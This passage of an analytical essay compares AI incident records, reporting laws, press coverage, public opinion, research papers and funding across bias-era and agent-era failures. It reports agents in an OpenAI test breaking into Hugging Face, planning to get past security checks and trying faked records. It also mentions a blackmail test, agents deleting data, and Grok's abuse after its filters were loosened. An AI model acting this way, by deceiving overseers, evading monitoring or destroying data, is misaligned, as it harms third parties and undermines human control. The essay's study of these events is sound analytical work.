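The editors' choices can also shift the numbers the other way. Atherton had been searching news and fact-checking services in southeastern Europe for incidents the database had missed. Nine of the 22 scams came from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria, and at least seven of those nine date from 2023 or 2024. Without those nine, the table would have 13 scams, fewer than its 16 political entries, although at least one of the political entries also came from Bulgaria. The table is therefore a poor guide to what went wrong specifically in early 2026.

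The agent count is probably also too low because harm by agents can stay private. A deepfake advertisement has to be public to work, so a fact-checker can find it. But when an agent deletes a folder of family photos, as one reportedly did, the public finds out only if the owner complains.

### What companies must report

The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its results. *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), the European Commission's draft guidance for companies, lists these results as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Because breaches of these rights laws count, illegal discrimination can be a serious incident even if nobody is physically hurt.

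California's law is narrower. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers only models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Their developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
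- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve an AI model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

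| Event | EU serious incident? | California critical safety incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal discrimination | Yes, if it breaches laws protecting fundamental rights | No |
| One death | Yes | Only through loss of control or interference with the weights |
| Serious property damage | Yes | Only as part of a catastrophe costing over $1 billion |
| Loss of control | Only if it leads to a listed harm | Only if it causes injury, death or a catastrophe |
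| Deceiving the developer | Only if it leads to a listed harm | Yes, if it materially increases catastrophic risk |

The last row is the clearest sign in either law that the meaning of failure has changed. California requires a report when a model deceives its developer, even if the deception harms nobody. The rule excludes deception in a test "designed to elicit this behavior", so laboratory results like Anthropic's blackmail test would not count.

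The reporting requirement for loss of control is weaker. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, amendments limited some categories to incidents that actually result in harm. A developer that loses control of a model for a week but regains it before anyone is hurt therefore doesn't have to report a loss of control, although a regulator looking for early warnings would presumably want to know about it.

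The Hugging Face break-in does not clearly fall under SB 53. Nobody was injured and the damage was limited, so only the rule on deception could plausibly apply. The agents planned ways to get past automatic security checks and tried out faked records, in a test OpenAI had designed to provoke hacking, not deception. But lawyers could still dispute whether the deception was aimed at OpenAI's monitoring and whether it made a catastrophe materially more likely.

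Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, considers the break-in reportable under the AI Act but warns that future incidents may not be. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the break-in. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, it filed no formal report on the "RubyGems" security incident, which was discovered later. Euractiv noted that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

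By October 2026 the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape from testing, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disputed the Act's reach. One difficulty is that the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model.

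The older kind of failure has a reporting problem too. Providers of "high-risk" systems were due to start reporting serious incidents in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that an amendment has since postponed the main obligations for many of these systems, including software used in hiring and policing, to December 2027. The reporting duty is in a different part of the Act, but it may achieve little until those obligations apply. The EU may therefore enforce its law against hacking agents before it enforces it against biased hiring software.

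These laws may not improve the public record. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but exempts the reports from California's public records law.

### What the press warned about

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared news coverage from the six months before ChatGPT's release with coverage from the six months after. They collected 5,846 articles from 18 popular free news sites in the US, Britain and India and used software to label semantic frames, the situations that words call to mind. For example, "warn" implies a speaker and a danger.

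The sites published 132 articles a month about AI before ChatGPT's release and 842 after it. The share containing at least one frame related to danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. That works out to about 50 such articles a month before the release and 380 after it, so most of the increase came from the sites publishing more about AI rather than from the higher share.

Sentences containing danger frames also presented AI as the source of the danger about twice as often in the later period. Two people each read 200 sentences from each period. One judged that AI was the source in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other in 31% and 67.5%. Some of the new dangers were specific, such as fraud and cheating in exams, but vague threats from AI also roughly doubled, to between 28% and 30.5% of the later sentences.

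ChatGPT may not be the only cause of the change, because those six months also included Sydney's declarations of love and the open letter calling for a pause. The share of sentences describing AI as thinking or communicating fell from 3.2% to 2.3%, so reporters did not simply start treating AI as a character.

A larger study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), suggests that extinction never dominated the news. It covers 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, that each mentioned one or more negative effects of AI.

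| Type of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and loss of human contact | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content, such as child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential, including misalignment and loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

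Discrimination and bias alone appeared in 13.0% of articles, nearly twice the share for all existential risks. The percentages are approximate because a language model sorted the articles. In a sample the researchers checked, it put about 15% of the effects it had summarised into a clearly wrong category. The researchers also had to leave out most of the articles they found, often because of paywalls.

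The same team found that news outlets can use the same label while disagreeing about what failed. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), which uses overlapping data from six countries, discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1% of articles from right-wing American outlets and 24.9% of those from left-wing ones. The right-wing outlets complained about Google's Gemini drawing America's founding fathers as people of colour and about chatbots biased against conservatives. The left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour and the wrongful arrest of Porscha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after a false facial recognition match. Both groups would call AI biased, but a fix that satisfied one might look like a new failure to the other.

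In articles on system safety, left-wing outlets wrote about ChatGPT's weak safeguards, while right-wing outlets concentrated on AI that might wipe out humanity or escape human control. The data end in October 2024, before the Replit deletion, so neither study can show how the press wrote about agents afterwards.

### What people fear

The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked US adults how they feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022. It rose to 52% in the summer of 2023, and was 51% in 2024 and 50% in June 2025.

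The jump came as coverage grew and became more alarming, so news may have influenced opinion, though people were also trying chatbots for themselves. This question measures how much people worry but not what they worry about, so a person who feared biased software in 2021 and rogue agents in 2025 would have given the same answer both times.

Another Pew survey, from 2024, found that 66% of the public were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, 56% about job losses and 55% about biased decisions. Experts were about as worried about inaccuracy (70%) and bias (55%), but only 25% were that worried about jobs. People's main fears were close to the concerns behind *Mata* and COMPAS. All these surveys came before the Hugging Face break-in, so they can't show whether it changed anyone's mind.

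Some researchers have feared that talk of extinction would make people care less about existing harms. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors made a related complaint about the pause letter in 2023. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this fear in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then measured the participants' concerns.

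Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. They still worried much more about immediate harms than existential ones.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which one fear replaces another in a person's mind. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage, since participants read only a few headlines and answered questions soon afterwards. The experiments also did not test competition for legislative time. A person can easily take on a second worry, but a legislature that spends a month on extinction has a month less for discrimination.

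### New meanings beside the old ones

The four kinds of evidence differ on which failures matter most. Scams are the largest group of recent entries in the incident database, economic harm is the most common single theme in the global news sample, and Americans worry more about false information than about bias or jobs. California's law covers these problems only if they contribute to a catastrophe.

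The sources disagree partly because they can record different things. If a company replaces 200 clerks with software that works perfectly, a newspaper can report the job losses and a survey can measure the fear of more. An incident database would probably have no entry, because the software did nothing unexpected and there may be no single event to record. If an agent deletes one family's photos, the database can easily record the incident, but it would barely affect a national poll.

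The evidence suggests that new meanings of failure have joined the old ones rather than replaced them. The entries from early 2026 include fake legal citations, a wrongful arrest after a facial recognition error, and agents that deleted data. The EU's definition covers discrimination, and EU officials are trying to apply the same law to escaped agents. California's SB 53 defines failure almost entirely in terms of catastrophe and control, but it leaves the state's protections against discrimination in place.

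However, reports of bias could keep increasing while making up a smaller share of what people call failure than they did in 2018. A three-month sample of entries, some about events years earlier, cannot show whether that has happened.

An early kind of chatbot scandal recurred in July 2025, when Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and produced antisemitic abuse shortly after an update relaxed its safety filters. Stanford HAI reports that xAI removed the posts, temporarily suspended Grok's text replies and called the problem a failure of content controls. Critics replied that weakening the filters had made the harm predictable. People had made much the same criticism in 2016 of Microsoft's decision to let its chatbot Tay learn from strangers.

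## Which failures drew research papers and money

Unlike calling an event a failure, studying it takes people and money. If the changing meaning of AI failure influenced research, papers and grants should have shifted toward each kind of failure after it became known. Papers are easier to count than grants because conferences publish everything they accept.

### Counting the papers

Silva and Oduro examined 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Seven of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing, and three, including FAccT, cover ethics and society. An AI model classified each paper as ethics, safety, reliability or general machine learning, based on its title and abstract. It put borderline papers in ethics or safety, and those two classes together held 8,374 candidates. A second version of the model then removed candidates that raised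 the concern only as a side note, leaving 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of all accepted papers. Most of that growth came after 2023, with the share rising from 1.5% that year to 4.0% in 2024. Ethics papers stayed between about 5% and 7% throughout and made up 6.0% in 2025, the year safety passed ethics.

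The researchers checked the sorting by having another developer's model label samples of the papers. Its labels matched the original model's 98% of the time on whether a paper belonged to either ethics or safety. Where the two models' labels differed on an important point, one researcher read the abstract and sided with the original model in 96 of 131 cases. Many individual papers were probably still mislabeled, but not enough to produce a thirteenfold rise in safety's share.

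### How the definitions affect the result

Silva and Oduro gave the models a narrow definition of safety, as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, because AI companies' safety policies use a similar one. Research on making narrower systems robust went into the reliability class. A paper about cars that fail to recognise pedestrians would not count as safety, although the public would probably call it that.

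*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) uses a broader definition of safety than Silva and Oduro do, one that includes robustness. Of the 4,317 papers in both studies, Roytburg and Miller classify 1,882 as safety, while Silva and Oduro classify about 680. The two studies mostly agree on which papers are ethics.

Whether safety has more papers than ethics depends on how the papers are classified. Silva and Oduro count interpretability, the study of how models work internally, as safety even when it uses only toy models. This and related work made up about a third of the safety papers in 2025. Without it, safety would have had about 865 papers that year, compared with 1,213 in ethics. But more than a fifth of the ethics papers concern privacy, and many of these are mathematical papers on training models without exposing personal data.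 Moving them out of ethics would increase safety's lead.

The growth itself survives these adjustments. Even without interpretability, safety went from about 15 papers to about 865 in five years.

### The subjects of the papers

Silva and Oduro also recorded each paper's main subject. The table lists some of these subjects, each roughly matched to the famous failure it most resembles.

| Subject | Papers, 2020–2025 | Similar failure |
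|---|---|---|
| Fair allocation of opportunities and resources | 883 | COMPAS |
| Stereotypes and other social bias | 690 | Google Photos |
| Attacking models to find their weaknesses (red-teaming) | 422 | Tay |
| Training models to behave as intended | 398 | Bing's chatbot |
| Systems that work worse for some groups | 205 | *Gender Shades* |
| Safety of groups of agents | 19 | The Hugging Face break-in |
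| Scheming and deception | 14 | The blackmail test |

*Mata v. Avianca* and the Tempe crash have no row because truthfulness and the reliability of narrower systems fell outside both ethics and safety.

Of the papers, 1,778 are about problems like the discrimination scandals of 2015 to 2018, and 33 are about problems like the recent failures of agents. Catastrophic risk dominates public arguments for safety research, but scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological weapons and the control of untrustworthy models together account for only 28 papers, or 1.3% of safety research.

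This is partly because the data stop in 2025, and a conference paper can take a year to write and publish. Safety researchers also publish much of their newest work outside conferences. Anthropic's blackmail test, for instance, appeared as a company post, so a count of conference papers excludes it.

The growth in safety papers came mostly from research on chatbots. Papers about attacking models, defending them or restricting what they do rose from about six in 2020 (18% of safety papers) to nearly 770 in 2025 (60%). ChatGPT's release, the Bing chatbot's threats and the open letters of 2023 all came within seven months of one another, so the timing of the 2024 jump is not enough to tell which of them contributed to it. Chatbots were also now available to anyone, which gave researchers a simpler reason to attack them.

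Lawsuits seem to have had little effect on what AI companies publish. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from five leading companies and six American universities, dating from January 2020 to March 2025. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with subjects such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, hallucination or copyright, compared with 6% of the universities' papers. Yet by March 2025 lawyers were already citing cases invented by AI, and families were suing Character.AI. The study does not cover unpublished company research, and Strauss and colleagues think companies withhold more than they used to. It also ended before OpenAI published its theory of hallucination.

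### Two groups that seldom write together

Safety papers and many ethics papers appear at the same conferences, but different people tend to write them. Roytburg and Miller started with more than 100,000 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and kept 6,442 on safety or ethics. They scored each paper by how many safety terms and how many ethics terms it matched, scored each author on all of their papers, and traced who had written with whom. Among the 4,564 people with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same community. If people had paired up at random, the figure would have been about half at most.

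Some of this separation comes from the method. A shared paper counts toward each co-author's score, so co-authors are likely to get similar labels. About half of the 4,564 authors also had mixed scores, so many researchers use terms from both fields. But the links between the fields are fragile. Just 5% of the papers supply more than 85% of them, and removing the 200 best-connected authors raises the share of collaborations within one community to 89.7%.

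*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,770 AI ethics papers with 1,780 AI safety papers. Ethics researchers wrote largely about injustice and harms that people had already suffered, while safety researchers tried to anticipate what more capable systems might do. Both groups were concerned about opaque systems, irreproducible results, and weak governance.

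The contrast may look sharper than it is. All the ethics papers came from two ethics conferences, and many of the safety papers came from organisations already known for safety work. The comparison therefore left out fairness papers from machine-learning conferences, which might have made the contrast less sharp.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways of dealing with the divide. Each side can try to discredit the other, ignore it, attend the same conferences without addressing its arguments, or argue openly and work on shared problems. They recommend the last, starting with particular problems rather than philosophical agreement. An agent that screens job applicants would be a good first case, because a fairness researcher could check the log of its actions for discrimination and a safety researcher could use the same log to check whether it had ignored its instructions.

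### Where the money went

Funding is harder to track than papers because companies seldom publish their internal research spending and nobody keeps a complete list of grants.

A programme on fairness in AI, run by the US National Science Foundation (NSF) with Amazon, is one of the clearer cases of funding for AI ethics. Amazon announced that it and NSF would each commit up to $10 million over three years. NSF (2019) asked interested researchers to write in by 10 May 2019. According to Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021), NSF chose a group of projects each year, beginning in 2020, and Amazon had no part in selecting them. NSF reported that the 2022 group would receive up to $9.5 million.

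Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of safety research. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. In March 2017 it gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017) records a grant of almost $2 million that month to an Oxford institute that studied threats to humanity's long-term future. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) records a grant of $3.75 million to the institute named in its title.

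These sums are small compared with recent funding. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published in September 2026, reports that the organisation committed $351 million in 2025 to AI safety, security and the training of new researchers, and forecasts more than $1 billion for 2026. The organisation gave a little over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, including global health and animal welfare, according to Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

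| Date | Funder and recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy to OpenAI | $30 million |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy to the Future of Humanity Institute | $2.0 million |
| October 2017 | Open Philanthropy to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $3.75 million over three years |
| 2019 | NSF and Amazon, for fairness research | Up to $20 million over three years |
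| 2023 | UK government, for the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute | £100 million |
| 2024 | Canadian government, for its AI safety institute | C$50 million over five years |
| 2024 | Open Philanthropy, all AI safety | $168 million |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving, all AI safety | $351 million |
| February 2026 | UK Alignment Project, first grants | Over £27 million in the fund |
| June 2026 | Google DeepMind and partners, for research on groups of agents | Up to $10 million |
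| July 2026 | Coefficient Giving to Resolution, a new alignment non-profit | $160 million, of which $52 million is conditional |
| 2026 (forecast) | Coefficient Giving, all AI safety | Over $1 billion |

The rows can't be added up. The grant to Resolution is part of Coefficient Giving's 2026 total, for example, and the governments' figures are plans that may cover several years. But at its 2026 rate, Coefficient Giving commits as much in about a week as the NSF and Amazon promised for fairness research over three years.

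That comparison understates the funding for fairness research, which also gets money from universities, ordinary government grants and other foundations. Tallies that outsiders have built from public announcements can't correct it, because they list only safety grants and miss many of those. One tally puts Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety in 2024 at about $28 million, while the funder reports six times as much for a somewhat wider category. The tallies also leave out most of what companies spend on their own staff, so a subject like interpretability, which Anthropic studies in-house, can look almost unfunded. Nobody seems to have built a comparable list for fairness.

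### Testing cause by date

Hugging Face first reported an attack on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI admitted five days later that its agents had broken in. Two large funding commitments came before this event, though they look like responses to it.

Google DeepMind announced the fund for research on groups of agents before the break-in, in *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), dated 11 June. The fund supports work on how agents' collective abilities emerge, how to build realistic test environments, and how to monitor and control many agents at once. The announcement bases its case on a prediction that millions of agents built by different organisations will soon deal with one another, and it criticises most safety tests for looking at one model at a time. The break-in later made these questions urgent, and it may have influenced the research because applications stayed open until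 8 August.

Pirate Wires (2026) reported on 10 July that Resolution had announced its grant that week. On the same day, an agent found Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution's post, says the grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation, so the talks must have begun by about the end of May. The post gives two main reasons for acting now. AI systems have become good enough to help with the theory of alignment, and more money is becoming available for safety research. It also warns that superintelligence might arrive within a few years.

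Donors made the 2017 grants to prevent failures that they expected but that nobody had yet suffered. Open Philanthropy had begun funding technical safety research in 2015, before OpenAI described the boat that drove in circles and before Amodei and colleagues set out their research programme on accidents in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

The break-in happened too late to have caused these grants, but some earlier failures could have. By June 2026 agents had deleted the databases of SaaStr and PocketOS. The UK's Alignment Project, which funds independent research on making AI act as people intend, was first announced in summer 2025, shortly after Anthropic published its blackmail test. The UK AI Security Institute, which runs the project, justifies it partly by "signs from small-scale experiments" that advanced AI could undermine its intended objectives. The institute does not name the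 experiments, but a forecast like this can be based on failures that researchers provoke in the laboratory.

It is less clear whether the break-in affected Coefficient Giving's spending. The funder committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. It had time to react to the break-in, since it can approve grants quickly. A mathematics institute got approval for $10 million 12 days after the first conversation. Coefficient Giving's post gives other reasons for the increase, chiefly rapid progress in AI and an expected wave of new donations. But in describing a recommendation of more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, the post also mentions that Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate the break-in. The break-in probably strengthened the case for funding Redwood, which Coefficient Giving already favoured. It does not seem to have started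 the expansion, because Berger had announced in March plans to "significantly scale" giving.

Funding for fairness research looks more like a response to failures. The NSF and Amazon programme opened three years after ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, one year after *Gender Shades*, and less than a year after the second audit found that Amazon's own product misclassified almost a third of darker-skinned women. In its announcement, Amazon spoke of keeping customers' trust. This evidence is only circumstantial, and an NSF official told Nextgov that the agency had been paying for such research "for some time".

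Clearer responses to failures appear outside the grant lists. Outsiders began auditing commercial face-analysis products after individual errors had become public, and companies began selling citation checkers after lawyers had filed invented cases. OpenAI changed its training and monitoring after the break-in and said so. In cases like these, whoever the failure has embarrassed or might cost money pays for the response out of an ordinary business budget. A donor, however, can pay for research on a failure that has not yet harmed anyone and so has no customers for a fix. This may be why the published grants make safety funding look more far-sighted than it is as a whole.

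### Beliefs, wealth, demand and politics

If failures did not cause most of the grants, the best explanation for the early ones is the donors' beliefs about future AI, since very little else could have persuaded anyone to spend millions on the behaviour of machines that did not exist. Such beliefs still matter. The head of Coefficient Giving's work on AI safety and biosecurity lists two successes of the technology, agents that write code and the revenue of AI companies, among the reasons for expecting powerful AI sooner. A donor who thinks AI is dangerous because it may become very capable will give more when it works well, even in a year with no accidents.

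The expansion required money as well as beliefs. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports a projection by Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, that wealth from AI will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The projection covers all causes and depends on Anthropic and OpenAI going public. Resolution expects the same increase in funding. Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on their valuations. A failure serious enough to collapse their share prices would also reduce the money available to study it.

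Companies also pay for outside research directly. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the first round of the Alignment Project supports 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business are also backers. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the money does not influence which projects the institute selects. Even without such influence, researchers who hope for a second grant might choose their subjects cautiously.

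Commercial demand explains the papers better than it explains the grants. A company cannot easily sell a chatbot that insults people or gives instructions for making a bomb, so training models to behave and attacking them to find weaknesses are part of making the product. Strauss and colleagues found that companies' published safety research increasingly concentrates on alignment and on testing models before release, while their attention to bias has waned. By early 2025, only academic researchers still paid much attention to ethics and bias. Commercial demand reflects customers' concerns, which is a problem for the people those customers use the system on. A bank, for example, will notice its chatbot swearing at clients sooner than a small disparity in who gets a loan.

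Politics has affected safety and fairness research differently. Governments became large funders from 2023, when Britain and the United States set up safety institutes. In February 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and later that year the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The British institute launched the Alignment Project within months of its change of name, which suggests that it was still interested in safety. "Security" is easier to defend to a government that wants growth and worries about foreign rivals, while fairness researchers have had no similarly convenient term for their work. Silva and Oduro note that research associated with diversity and inclusion has come under political attack, which could reduce work on bias regardless of how much funding safety receives.

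### Did safety displace ethics?

The main complaint against safety research, which Roytburg and Miller call the "distraction argument", is that work on speculative catastrophes draws limited talent, money and attention away from people whom AI is already harming, many of them from marginalised groups. Safety researchers complain in turn that demands for justice or inclusion are often too vague for an engineer to build into a model.

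Silva and Oduro make the distraction argument more forcefully, writing that safety has overshadowed ethics through political and monetary influence and turned policy away from present harms. Their evidence includes the safety frameworks in which AI companies promise extra precautions once a model becomes dangerous enough. Most of these frameworks cover weapons, hacking and loss of control, but no amount of discrimination triggers the precautions. Nvidia's and Cohere's are exceptions. These frameworks determine which tests companies build, so the omission can spread into research.

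In Silva and Oduro's count, about 11% of safety papers mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. None of the 2,182 safety papers mentions Black communities. Several studies did find that filters for toxic language, and some alignment training, disadvantage particular racial groups, especially speakers of African American English, but the researchers presented these findings as ethics. Because Silva and Oduro had told their models to classify social bias as ethics in most cases, they also checked the wording of each abstract separately. Of 254 papers focused on race, three described the harm in the language of safety.

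This is convincing evidence of neglect, but displacement is a stronger claim, that ethics research would have been larger if safety research had been smaller. The number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled between 2020 and 2025, from 318 to 1,213, while their share of all papers stayed roughly the same because the conferences almost tripled in size. Their share fell only at the machine-learning and language conferences, to 4.2%, while the share of safety papers reached 6.4%. Conferences that grew this much did not have to reject fairness papers to accept more papers on chatbots.

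The philanthropic money probably did not come at the expense of work on fairness either. Donors who gave because they feared human extinction would otherwise more likely have funded pandemic prevention than audits of bail software. Hoes and Gilardi also found, in experiments with headlines about catastrophe, that one worry does not simply displace another in readers' minds.

Displacement of one research topic by another is more plausible where the number of researchers or amount of money is fixed. A company with 50 researchers on responsible AI can move 20 of them from bias to alignment, and a doctoral student can write only one thesis. The decline of bias research at AI companies is consistent with displacement, but pressure from customers or politicians could also have caused it. Distinguishing these causes would require following individual teams and grants over time to see what work they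 gave up.

Silva and Oduro also draw on work by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who trace the safety movement's ideas to eugenics. That history may help explain whose suffering the movement's founders thought about, but it doesn't show whether an agent can break out of a sandbox.

Defenders of safety research can reply that its warnings came true. Coefficient Giving writes that people who expected powerful AI soon are "looking increasingly correct". That claim is about the speed of AI progress, but the break-in provides some evidence of danger too. Agents exploited a measure of success, escaped their restrictions and harmed a company that had no part in the test, much as safety researchers had said such systems might. If donors had waited for an event like this before funding safety research, Redwood might not have had a chief scientist to send to OpenAI's offices.

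The reply justifies having funded safety research early. It is a weaker defence of what the field then studied, because six years of conference papers include only 19 on groups of agents and two on control. Some of the ethics researchers' own warnings also came true, such as Buolamwini and Gebru's about wrongful arrests.
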